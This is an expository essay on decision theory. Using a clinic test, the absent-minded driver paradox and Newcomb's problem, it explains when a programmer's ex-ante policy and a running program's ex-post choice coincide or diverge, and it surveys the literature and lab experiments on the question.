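# Ex-ante and ex-post policy choice: why a programmer and the running program can rationally prefer different actions on the same input

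## What a policy is, and when planning and acting agree

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every input an agent might observe before it acts, such as a test result or a message from someone else. An agent, or its designer, can choose a policy ex ante, before any input has arrived, by picking the rule with the highest expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities). The alternative is to choose ex post, which means waiting for the input, updating on it and then picking the best action. Ex post here means after the input is known but before the outcome is, a stage that economists often call "interim".

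The two standpoints can be assigned to a programmer, who writes the rule, and a program, which must act once it receives an input. The program need not be software. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents have the same interests, and the policy is the collection of instructions they receive. Saying that a program "prefers" an action means only that the action has the higher expected utility under the program's updated probabilities. The programmer and the program always have the same goals, so they usually prefer the same action on the same input.

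### One program, solved twice

Suppose a program reads one patient's medical test and either treats the patient or does not. Of every 1,000 such patients, 100 are sick. The test is positive for 90 of the sick patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. The utility is 100 for a healthy patient who is untreated, 90 for a healthy patient who is treated and has the side effects, 60 for a sick patient who is treated, and 0 for a sick patient who is untreated.

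The programmer has four policies to compare. The table splits each policy's expected utility into the part from positive results and the part from negative results.

| Policy | From positives | From negatives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only on a positive | 21.6 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| Never treat | 18.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| Always treat | 21.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Treat only on a negative | 18.0 | 65.4 | 83.4 |

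The program chooses after it receives the test result. Of the 270 patients who test positive, 90 are sick, so the probability of disease is one third. Treating is then worth 80 and not treating about 67. Of the 730 who test negative, 10 are sick, so treating is worth about 89.6 and not treating about 98.6. The program therefore treats after a positive result and not after a negative one, which is the policy the programmer picked.

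The columns of the table show why. Each holds only two different numbers, because what a policy earns from positive results depends only on what it does with positive results. The 21.6 is the 27 per cent chance of a positive times the 80 that treating is worth after one. In general, write $s$ for the facts the agent cannot see (here, sick or healthy), $x$ for the input, $f$ for the policy and $u$ for utility. Then

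$$EU(f)=\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{x}P(x\mid s)\,u(s,f(x))=\sum_{x}P(x)\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\,u(s,f(x)).$$

The middle step factors the joint probability of facts and input in the other order; lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present it in terms of losses to minimise. The inner sum on the right-hand side is the expected utility of the action $f(x)$ given the input $x$. Each input contributes one term, each term contains one entry of the rule, and the weights $P(x)$ are fixed, so maximising each term maximises the sum.

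With two actions and twenty inputs, there are over a million deterministic policies, but this shortcut requires calculating only forty expected utilities. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* that statistical practitioners usually compute the ex-post rule and claim ex-ante optimality for it. An input with probability zero doesn't affect a policy's expected utility, so a best policy may prescribe any action for it. Randomising gains nothing here, since an average of two actions' expected utilities cannot exceed the higher one.

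### What the argument assumes

The algebra goes through only if four things hold.

1. Each input arrives at most once, and the program forgets nothing that it has observed or done.
2. The chance of an input, and the facts behind it, do not depend on the policy.
3. The payoff after one input does not depend on what the policy prescribes for another.
4. Programmer and program apply the same standard: the same utilities and the same prior (the probabilities held before any input), which the program updates on what it observes.

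Small changes to the clinic example show what each of these excludes. Suppose the laboratory sometimes sends a patient's result twice and the program keeps no record. The instruction "treat" then sometimes leads to a double dose, and a sum with one term per input no longer describes what happens. A driver who cannot tell two exits apart is in the same position.

Or suppose patients who want the drug learn the clinic's rule and find ways to test positive. Both the number of positives and the share of sick people among them then depend on the rule, so $P(x)$ and $P(s\mid x)$ are no longer fixed weights. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the usual assumption in artificial intelligence "dualistic": the agent affects the world around it only through its actions, and that world contains no other information about how the agent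 works. They accept this assumption for a chess program but think it is often false for agents that are part of the world they act on, where someone may be able to predict them.

Planning and acting can disagree when payoffs do not stay separate. Suppose an insurer reads the clinic's rule and pays a bonus worth 30 points when a patient tests positive, provided that the rule would also have treated a patient who tested negative. The bonus adds 0.27 × 30 = 8.1 points to the policy of treating everyone, raising its score to 95.1, above the previous best policy's 93.6. Once the program sees a negative result, however, leaving the patient alone still scores 98.6 and treating scores 89.6, because the bonus is paid only for positive results. The programmer and the program therefore prefer different actions for a patient who tests negative, though neither has miscalculated.

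A program that always values only the next ten steps changes its standard of evaluation at every step, perhaps without anyone noticing, because the ten steps it counts are different each time. Everitt and colleagues note that such planning is inconsistent over time, while planning up to a fixed final date is not.

The inconsistency economists know best comes from changing tastes. In 1956, Robert Strotz offered a framework that treats a person whose tastes change as a series of selves. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) defines a "sophisticated" agent as one who foresees the change, has no means of commitment, and so plans today around what she expects to do later. A programmer and a program with the same goals don't have this conflict, so changing tastes can be left aside.

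If the four conditions hold and both parties calculate correctly, the programmer and the program maximise the same sum and can differ only in how they break ties. If they calculate correctly and still disagree about which action is better, at least one condition has failed, as in each of the cases below.

### Plans with several steps

Many programs act more than once. The clinic's program might first decide whether to order a second test and then whether to treat. Game theorists describe such a problem as a tree and group its decision points into information sets. Two points belong to the same set if the agent cannot tell them apart when it has to choose. A policy assigns one action, or one lottery over actions, to each information set. The agent has perfect recall if all the points in each information set follow the same sequence of the agent's own observations and actions.

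A policy is time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches, no other plan for the remaining steps has a higher expected payoff given what the agent believes at that point. Piccione and Rubinstein state the standard result that, under perfect recall, a policy is optimal ex ante if and only if it is time consistent. This extends the clinic's table to decisions with several steps.

The argument, which they give for a somewhat more general case, has two halves. The first shows that an optimal plan is time-consistent. For any information set that the plan reaches with positive probability, the plan's total expected payoff is the sum of a part from courses of events that pass through the set and a part from those that don't. Under perfect recall, the agent's choices from that set onward cannot change the second part or the probability of reaching the set, and none of those choices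 also occurs on another branch. If a different continuation were better from that point, switching to it would therefore raise the total, so the plan could not have been optimal. The second half shows the converse, that a time-consistent plan is optimal. The probabilities of the information sets where the agent moves first are fixed, because no action of its own comes before them. A time-consistent plan does as well as possible from each of these sets, and its total expected payoff is the sum of those best values, weighted by the sets' probabilities, plus a constant for the courses of events in which the agent never moves.

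The result does not require perfect recall. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, reviews two weaker conditions that also suffice. Under "occurrence memory" the agent remembers everything it observed but may forget what it did. Under "A-loss recall" it may also forget something it observed, so long as it also forgets some past action of its own. Kline's earlier paper, *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002), shows that whenever a problem violates A-loss recall, some assignment of payoffs breaks the equivalence. So a program that has lost part of its log may still agree with its programmer, depending on which part it lost.

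### Planners who do not maximise expected utility

All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) compares solutions that fix every action in advance with solutions that settle each action at its own decision point. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility, but the equivalence breaks down once the agent follows some other rule. Some departures from expected utility are attractive nonetheless. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) notes that standard models of preference over time cannot in general be time consistent while also separating attitudes to time from attitudes to risk and allowing indifference about when a risk resolves.

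Caution is the departure that matters most in practice. A planner who does not trust any single prior may keep several and judge each option by its worst case among them, and agreement can then fail even in a one-step problem. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. An agent must predict whether $Y$ is 0 or 1, knows that 1 has probability 2/3, and will see a signal whose connection with $Y$ is entirely unknown. Before the signal arrives, the best rule is to ignore it and predict 1, for an expected loss of 1/3. After it arrives, whatever it is, every probability for $Y$ is compatible with it, and the cautious choice is to toss a fair coin. The choices differ because the ex-ante worst case is a single prior for all inputs together, while ex post the agent guards against a different bad prior at each input. Agreement returns if every observation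 is possible under every prior and the set of priors is "rectangular", meaning that it already contains every prior formed by combining different priors at different inputs. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find the same split for an official who must decide on a treatment from a study of a different population. In one of their cases, the effect in the study is either 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the estimate has a standard error of 1, and the effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the study by up to 1. The official minimizes worst-case expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action in hindsight. The ex-ante and ex-post rules would coincide with a single prior, but here the official treats everyone under the ex-ante rule if the estimate is zero or more and nobody otherwise, and under the ex-post rule treats with probability 0.75 after an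 estimate of zero or more and 0.25 after a negative one.

### Two ways to compute the value of an action

The phrase "the expected utility of an action given the input" is still ambiguous. An action's value depends on how probable the outcomes are if the agent takes it, and there are two accounts of what "if" means here.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as evidence and recommends the one with the highest expected utility conditional on being taken. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an outcome $e$ of an action $a$ has the probability $P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$, so considering an action can change the agent's beliefs about the hidden facts $s$. Their example is a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Suppose that half of all people carry it, that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of the others would pet a kitten,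 and that petting has a utility of 1 and the illness a utility of −10. Someone who pets the kitten has an 80 per cent chance of being a carrier and an expected utility of −7. Someone who does not has a 20 per cent chance and an expected utility of −2, so EDT recommends not petting it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It uses $P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$, where $do(a)$ means setting the action from outside and the hidden facts $s$ keep the probability they had before the agent considered acting. Petting a kitten doesn't cause infection, so the chance of being a carrier stays at one half. Petting then has an expected utility of −4 and refraining −5, so CDT recommends petting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich contrasts efficacy with auspiciousness: a good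 decision aims at a good outcome and not at signs of one. As Everitt and colleagues present the argument, defenders of EDT reply that if an action is more likely under some hidden facts than under others, taking it should inform the agent about those facts, whatever causes what.

In the clinic example, the two theories must agree. Once the program has the test result, its decision to treat gives no further evidence about whether the patient is sick, so $P(s\mid x,a)$ equals $P(s\mid x)$ and both formulas give the same numbers. The theories can differ only when an action is evidence about something it does not cause, such as a forecast someone has already made of that action.

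## The absent-minded driver: one input received twice

The clinic's program and its programmer prefer the same action partly because the program receives each patient's result only once. Piccione and Rubinstein built a case in which an agent can receive the same input twice without noticing. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit off the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this in advance, but he has no notepad or other device to keep count.

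Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, meaning that two points on the same path lie in one information set. Ordinary forgetting is milder, since an agent can lose track of an earlier message or move and still reach each information set at most once. The driver doesn't need a bad memory to be absentminded, because he could picture every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that this one is the seventeenth.

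Suppose for now that he cannot randomise. There is one input, an exit ahead, so he has two policies. If he exits whenever he sees an exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he always continues, he gets 1. Neither policy gets him home, and continuing is the better of the two.

He sets off and sees an exit. He was certain in the bar that this would happen, so he has apparently learned nothing, and his preferences haven't changed. But under his plan he passes both exits, so this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1, so he would like to exit. That conclusion is unstable too, because a driver who exits whenever he sees an exit never gets past the first one. He must therefore be at the first exit now, where he ought to continue.

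Piccione and Rubinstein attribute the problem to a conflict between two principles. One is to carry out the best plan unless information or tastes have changed. The other is to choose, at every point, whatever has the highest expected payoff given one's current beliefs. In the clinic, both principles led to the same treatment.

### The plan and the view from the road

Randomising helps the driver, though it did not help the clinic. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit he reaches, he ends up in the disastrous area half the time, at home a quarter of the time and at the motel a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 1.25. He needs a fresh toss at each exit, because a single toss in the bar that settled both exits would give him either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5.

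Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that a lottery at the point of action can beat every fixed rule only if the agent is absent-minded. Otherwise, each information set comes up at most once on any path, so the expected payoff is linear in the probability used there, and a probability of 0 or 1 does at least as well as any in between. When a path runs through the same set twice, the probability is multiplied by itself, and the expected payoff can peak between 0 and 1.

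Let $p$ be the chance that the driver continues at any exit he reaches. Judged from the bar,

$$EU(p)=(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope is $4-6p$, so the curve peaks at $p=2/3$, where the plan is worth 4/3.

On the road he needs a belief about which exit he has reached. Piccione and Rubinstein take it from long-run frequencies. If he follows the plan on 300 trips, he arrives at the first exit 300 times and at the second 200 times, so the probability that he is now at the first is 3/5. Suppose he then considers a new value of $p$ to use from here on, at this exit and at any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new value is worth $4p-3p^2$, as in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth $4(1-p)+p=4-3p$. Altogether,

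$$V(p)=\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25(4-3p)=1.6+1.2p-1.8p^2.$$

This peaks at $p=1/3$, where it equals 1.8, while keeping to $p=2/3$ gives 1.6. The driver planned to exit one time in three but now wants to exit two times in three.

He might look for a plan he would not want to revise. His belief about which exit he is at depends on the plan, because a driver who continues with probability $p$ is at the first exit on a fraction $\alpha=1/(1+p)$ of his arrivals. Given $\alpha$, the best new probability of continuing is $(7\alpha-3)/(6\alpha)$, which equals $(4-3p)/6$. This matches $p$ only when $p=4/9$, so the only time-consistent plan is to exit with probability 5/9. It earns 32/27 per trip, about 1.19, which is less than the best plan's 4/3. The only time-consistent plan therefore differs from the only best plan, so the equivalence that holds between the two properties under perfect recall fails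 in both directions.

The clinic's algebra does not apply here, because the driver receives his one input $1+p$ times per trip on average, so the policy determines how often each situation comes up. The conflict does not depend on randomising, since Piccione and Rubinstein give another problem in which the best plan involves no randomising and is worth 1, while an agent carrying it out values a different plan at 1.5.

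### Does he control one exit or both?

The figure of 1.8 rests on the assumption that the driver, by choosing now, also sets what he will do at the other exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations in the bar differ from those on the road but deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in their rejoinder *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, quote their argument that a driver at one exit "can determine the action only there". He can only predict what he will do at the other exit. Since he will reason there exactly as he reasons here, he should predict that he follows the plan there.

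Exiting and continuing now have the same expected payoff. Exiting is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected payoff is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If the driver continues at the first exit, he reaches the second, where he exits with chance 1/3 and continues with chance 2/3, for an expected payoff of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Any mixture of the two actions is also worth 8/5, so he has no reason to leave the plan.

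The tie occurs because the plan is optimal. Continuing instead of exiting gains 2 at the first exit and loses 3 at the second, and the driver weights each by how often that exit comes up. At the peak of $4p-3p^2$ the weighted gain and loss must cancel, or a small change in $p$ would improve the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original paper, where they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions of it. They proved that a best plan always passes this test, though a plan can also pass it without being best.

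Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, writes the payoff in a form that shows what happens away from the plan. If the driver continues here with chance $b$ and expects to continue with chance $c$ wherever he reaches an exit, his choice is worth

$$\frac{4b+4c-6bc}{1+c}.$$

He should continue for certain when $c$ is below 2/3 and exit for certain when it is above 2/3. The only value at which he has no reason to depart from what he expects himself to do is $c=2/3$.

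Schwarz also has two objections. The first is that the reply doesn't help a driver who has no suitable coin. If he expects to continue everywhere, exiting is better, by 2 to 1, and if he expects to exit everywhere, continuing is better, by 4 to 0. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, and they see no reason why a definition of rational choice should require a randomising device. Schwarz's second objection applies even if the driver has the right coin. A driver who is certain that he continues with chance 2/3 is indifferent between all his options. He should realise that he would be just as indifferent at the other exit, which makes it hard to see why he is entitled to be certain of 2/3. Aumann and colleagues hold that the driver can coordinate his two choices only at the planning stage. That answers Schwarz, but it means that the driver is confident in 2/3 because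 he made a plan, and the calculation at the exit shows only that he has no reason to abandon it.

Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, reaches a similar diagnosis by a different argument. The driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road, even though he expected it to. This change doesn't give him a reason to abandon the strategy, though it appears to.

Four other economists and computer scientists analysed the case, and Piccione and Rubinstein's rejoinder sorts their answers by whether there is a planning stage and how much of his later behaviour the driver controls. Gilboa's answer has no planning stage. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs, lets chance decide which acts first, and has each take the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium,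 one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time, the agent who exits acts second and they get home, so their average payoff is 2, which is more than the actual driver can achieve with any policy. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that Gilboa has changed the problem, and they doubt that anyone at an exit would think of himself as two independent people.

Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders only the first time he reaches an exit. A driver who is reconsidering then knows that he is at the first exit, and he repeats the calculation he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to justify. Perhaps a driver who wants to change the plan can infer that this must be his first opportunity. But a driver who is content with the plan could also draw inferences from that, and he has no grounds for ruling out the second exit.

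On Battigalli's account, the driver controls his present action and his behaviour in situations that his plan would never bring about, but he cannot send new orders to a point that the plan may reach. The plan may bring him to the second exit, so he controls only his action at the present exit, and 2/3 remains optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for some teams, but point out that an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery and still be able to tell them to open fire.

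According to Lipman, the argument for exiting with probability 5/9 assumes that the driver will follow the strategy he picks now both at this exit and at any later one. Lipman does not insist on this assumption, and he rejects the idea that there is a single correct way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him that neither view of control is compulsory. Aumann and colleagues had called the driver's supposed power over his choice at the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return by what process a driver comes to believe that changing his action now is a single event and gives no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

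Both sides have a point, because one is talking about causes and the other about evidence. The driver's choice at one exit does not cause his choice at the other, but he can infer one from the other because the same reasoning from the same information produces both. LessWrong's entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that this correlation arises from the agent's poor memory alone, without an outside predictor. As Schwarz points out, an evidential decision theorist lets the expected choice at the other exit vary with the choice at this one, while a causal decision theorist has reason to hold it fixed. None of this is an objection to the plan itself. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein say that committing to it is obviously the normative rule, but they leave open how a driver who reasons afresh at the exit could arrive at it.

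### A program that can replace itself

In a variant from their rejoinder, the driver unquestionably controls both exits. At each exit he runs a program that computes the rational probability of continuing for any problem of this form. After seeing the output, he types Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out its answer. If he types N, he replaces the program with one that continues with some other probability $p^*$ at this exit and any later one.

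A driver who trusts the program should presumably type Y whatever $p^*$ is. But suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and he believes he typed Y at any earlier exit. He then assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. Typing Y looks worth 1.6, and typing N looks worth $V(p^*)$, which is higher for every $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 2/3. At $p^*=1/3$, for example, it is 1.8. Replying that he controls only the present exit doesn't help, because the new program will also run at the next one.

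Yet a driver who always switches averages 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1 instead of 4/3, because he types N at the first exit on every trip and the new program runs from there.

On 300 trips, the driver arrives at an exit 500 times. Switching to 1/3 at the first exit lowers the expected payoff from 4/3 to 1, while switching at the second raises it from 2 to 3. If an outsider picked one of the 500 arrivals at random and switched programs there, the expected payoff would rise by 2/5 × 1 − 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is the promised gain from 1.6 to 1.8. The driver cannot get this gain, because if he is disposed to type N, he types it at the first exit and never has the chance to type it at the second. His expected payoff therefore falls from 4/3 to 1 on every trip. His belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit is correct only if he types Y there, which a driver disposed to type N does not do.

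He could correct for this by treating N as a sign that he is at the first exit. Typing N is then worth 1, so he types Y. But if he holds his belief fixed while comparing the two keys, his reasoning goes in a circle, because a driver who always types Y is at the second exit on two arrivals in five, where N is the better choice.

Piccione and Rubinstein observe that exiting with probability 5/9 is the only output for which Y is always consistent with maximising expected utility. They do not recommend it for that reason, because it is easy to devise another test that it fails. A programmer who judged outputs by average earnings would reject it.

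### Which exit is this?

All the calculations on the road rely on a self-locating belief, which is about which moment one is at rather than what the world is like. Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and on waking she cannot tell whether she has woken before. Schwarz applies the two standard answers to the driver. Suppose he tosses a fair coin at the first exit and continues on tails. When he finds himself at an exit, there are three possibilities: he is at the first and the coin will land heads, he is at the first and it will land tails, or he is at the second and it has landed tails. "Thirders" give each a probability of 1/3. "Halfers" keep heads at 1/2, because the coin is fair and the driver has learned nothing about it, and split the other half equally between the two tails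 cases. The probability of being at the first exit is therefore 2/3 for a thirder and 3/4 for a halfer. If the driver continues with probability $p$, these become $1/(1+p)$ and $1-p/2$.

Piccione and Rubinstein define both the thirder's beliefs, which are their long-run frequencies, and the halfer's. They consider both reasonable and say that the paradox survives under either. With the plan's $p=2/3$, the halfer assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. For a driver who controls both exits, the best chance of continuing is then 5/12 rather than the plan's 2/3, so the paradox does survive. The halfer's belief also undermines the reply of Aumann and colleagues. If the chance of continuing at the other exit is held at 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver is no longer indifferent.

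Schwarz argues that this is incomplete. A consistent halfer must also change the probability that the coin lands tails given that this is the first exit. For a coin with chance $b$ of tails, that probability becomes $b/(2-b)$, which for the planned coin is 1/2 rather than 2/3. The driver then gives the disastrous area a probability of 1/3, home 2/9 and the motel 4/9, as he did in the bar. If he also takes his choice here to be his choice everywhere, as an evidential decision theorist does, the expected payoff of each coin is $4b-3b^2$ on the road as well, and 2/3 is best in both places. But a halfer who is told that he is at the first exit, with a fair coin still in his hand, must then give tails a probability of 1/3, which is an odd belief to hold about a fair coin.

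Thirding leads the evidential decision theorist somewhere else. Piccione and Rubinstein held the belief at 3/5 while varying $p$, but if the driver's choice is evidence about what he does at every exit, it is also evidence about where he is. Letting both move together gives

$$\frac{(4b-3b^2)+b(4-3b)}{1+b}=\frac{8b-6b^2}{1+b},$$

which peaks at about $b=0.53$ with a value of about 1.67. The numerator shows what is wrong with using this as a guide to action. A trip that passes both exits enters it twice, although the driver gets his payoff only once. The formula gives an average over arrivals, and he lives on the average over trips.

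| How the driver reasons at an exit | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| He sets both exits, and his belief stays at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| He sets both exits, and belief and choice must fit each other | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| His choice is evidence about both exits, with thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| His choice is evidence about both exits, with Schwarz's halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| He sets this exit only and expects the plan at the other | 2/3 | 1.33 |

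One could also conclude that the driver's problem does not suit the usual theory. In Leonard Savage's account of expected utility, the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, and that if he acts the same way at both, it depends on what he is doing now. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, restore the independence by letting the driver reason, before he sets off, about how absent-minded he will be. In a second model, they describe his uncertainty in terms of his final destination and the time period, and find an optimal probability of continuing that differs from almost all others in the literature.

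Piccione and Rubinstein use a betting argument against halving. A fair coin decides whether an agent reaches a certain point once or twice, and on each visit the agent is offered a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the single-visit case and costs $1 otherwise. A halfer expects to gain 5 cents on each offer and accepts. Half the time the halfer gains $1.10, and the other half loses $1 both times, for an average loss of 45 cents. A thirder expects to lose 30 cents on each offer and declines.

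*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) adds a passenger who has no control over the car. At each of the two intersections, the car exits or continues with equal probability, and the passenger cannot tell the intersections apart. He can buy a ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of reaching the end, so a ticket loses $5 on average. When the passenger is at an intersection, the probability that it is the first is 2/3, so the chance of reaching the end is 1/3 and a ticket gains $3.33 on average. It seems strange that he should refuse a ticket at the start but buy one at the first intersection, since he was always certain to get there.

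But a policy of buying at every intersection gains $5 on average. Half the time he ends up with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winning ones. A ticket is worth its price only at the second intersection, but he can't follow a policy of buying there without also buying at the first. The policy breaks even at a ticket price of $33.33, which matches the thirder's probability of 1/3. Aumann and colleagues add that this is consistent with planning, since a passenger who decided at the start what to do at intersections would also plan to buy.

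These bets favour thirding because they pay once per arrival, whereas the drive home pays once per trip. Grove and Halpern, whose argument the rejoinder summarises, note that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, so at an exit he would refuse 4/3 to give up the trip. If he is offered 1.5 at every exit he reaches and trusts the figure of 8/5, he refuses each time and averages 4/3, whereas accepting at the first exit would give him 1.5 on every trip. In Grove and Halpern's account, the halfer's probabilities make the value at an exit equal the value in the bar. Which value the driver needs depends on how often the stake is paid, and judging a policy from the bar already takes that into account without using a self-locating belief.

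### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods cannot make people absent-minded, and tested Gilboa's game with two agents instead. According to Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, two subjects formed a team with identical payoffs, and each decided at one exit without knowing which exit it was or whether the partner had already moved. When subjects were randomly paired with new partners each time, *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* reports strong support for the equilibrium that coincides with the plan made in the bar. When the same two people stayed together, they settled into one exiting and the other staying on. A pair can use their shared history to coordinate this way, but a lone driver can't because he cannot tell his two selves apart.

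Deck and Sarangi see a complication in using a second person, because someone who exits is gambling with a partner's money as well as his own and may hold back for that reason. They instead tried to make individual subjects forget by dividing their attention. The subjects, 54 undergraduates at the University of Arkansas, made decisions on handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a subject saw a road map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay, while also matching a letter for 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The response to the first showing was used as the subject's choice at the first exit, and the response to the second showing as the choice at the second exit.

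Subjects then took a paid memory test. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, they recognised an average of 7.53 of 14 correctly, where guessing would give 7. The difference was statistically detectable but small enough that, for the purposes of the experiment, the subjects had forgotten. They were still thinking, though, because they did far better than chance on maps where leaving at once or staying to the end was plainly best.

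In the last phase, which tested planning, subjects saw four maps without time pressure and made one choice per map that applied to both exits. Two of the maps were "paradox" maps, on which a driver who can't randomise should plan to stay but, on reaching an exit, should want to leave. One of these adds 1 to every payoff in the original problem, giving 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end. During the timed phase, 65 per cent of subjects took the first exit on this map, the worst outcome available, and 22 per cent stayed to the end. On the same map, 54 per cent chose to stay when planning but had left at the first exit when acting, and only 24 per cent had ended up where their plan would have taken them. On the other paradox map, with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, these last two figures were 57 and 31 per cent.

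People evidently exit more often than they plan to, but the experiment is weaker evidence about why. Subjects made their plans after they had acted, and a plan had to be the same fixed action at both exits. In the timed phase, they could act differently at the two showings, or in effect randomise. The best randomised plan was to exit with a probability of 33 per cent on one paradox map and 25 per cent on the other, and Deck and Sarangi's data are inconsistent with both figures.

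On a map that pays 2 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 4 at the end, 64 per cent of people took the first exit. This is harder to explain, because even a driver who thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit should stay on the road. Exiting is worth 3.5 on average and the end is worth 4. On a map with every payoff lower by 1, only 36 per cent took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi call the 64 per cent result perplexing. They consider false memory, the impression of having seen a map before, but that should affect every map alike. Whatever led people to exit on the first map may also explain some of the exits on the paradox maps.

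## Newcomb's problem: what changes with the date of programming

The absent-minded driver's two choices match because he makes both by the same reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice matches a forecast that someone else has already made. The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor examined the agent earlier and put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all this but doesn't know what the predictor forecast.

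Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose that the predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains $1,000,000. The expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for both, so an EDT agent takes one. CDT holds the contents fixed, because the agent's choice can't alter them. Whatever the probability that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so a CDT agent takes both.

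With these sums, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be usefully accurate with present-day technology, by examining people and exploiting ordinary statistical patterns. He thinks taking both boxes is plainly right in these realistic cases. He also insists that the agent must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. If the agent did this thinking earlier, it could influence the forecast, and there would no longer be a reason for CDT and EDT to recommend different choices.

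In the clinic example, planning and acting had to agree partly because the policy did not affect the facts behind an input. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent always sees the same two boxes, one of them opaque, but the chance that the opaque box is full depends on what the agent is disposed to do.

### When the programmer writes the program

Suppose the agent is a program and the predictor reads its code before filling the boxes. A programmer who accepts CDT writes the code the day before, so what she writes will cause the forecast. She can expect $990,000 if she writes "take one box" and $11,000 if she writes "take both", so she writes "take one box". If she instead writes a program that applies CDT once the boxes are in front of it, that program takes both, and the predictor, having read the code, has probably left the opaque box empty. The programmer and the program have the same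 goals and the same theory of choice, yet they prefer different actions on the same input.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) calculates how much influence the programmer needs. He imagines a policy-maker who can install a decision theory in a whole population. Installing one that takes one box costs each person $1,000 for certain, and gains them $1,000,000 multiplied by the amount by which the installation lowers the chance of a two-boxing forecast. One-boxing is therefore the better theory to install if it lowers that chance by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small sum to the large one. Whether it does depends on what the predictor looks at. A predictor who goes by age, sex and education would make the same forecast after the installation as before, even if those traits had predicted people's choices very well until then. A predictor who watches eye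 movements or neural activity might notice the change.

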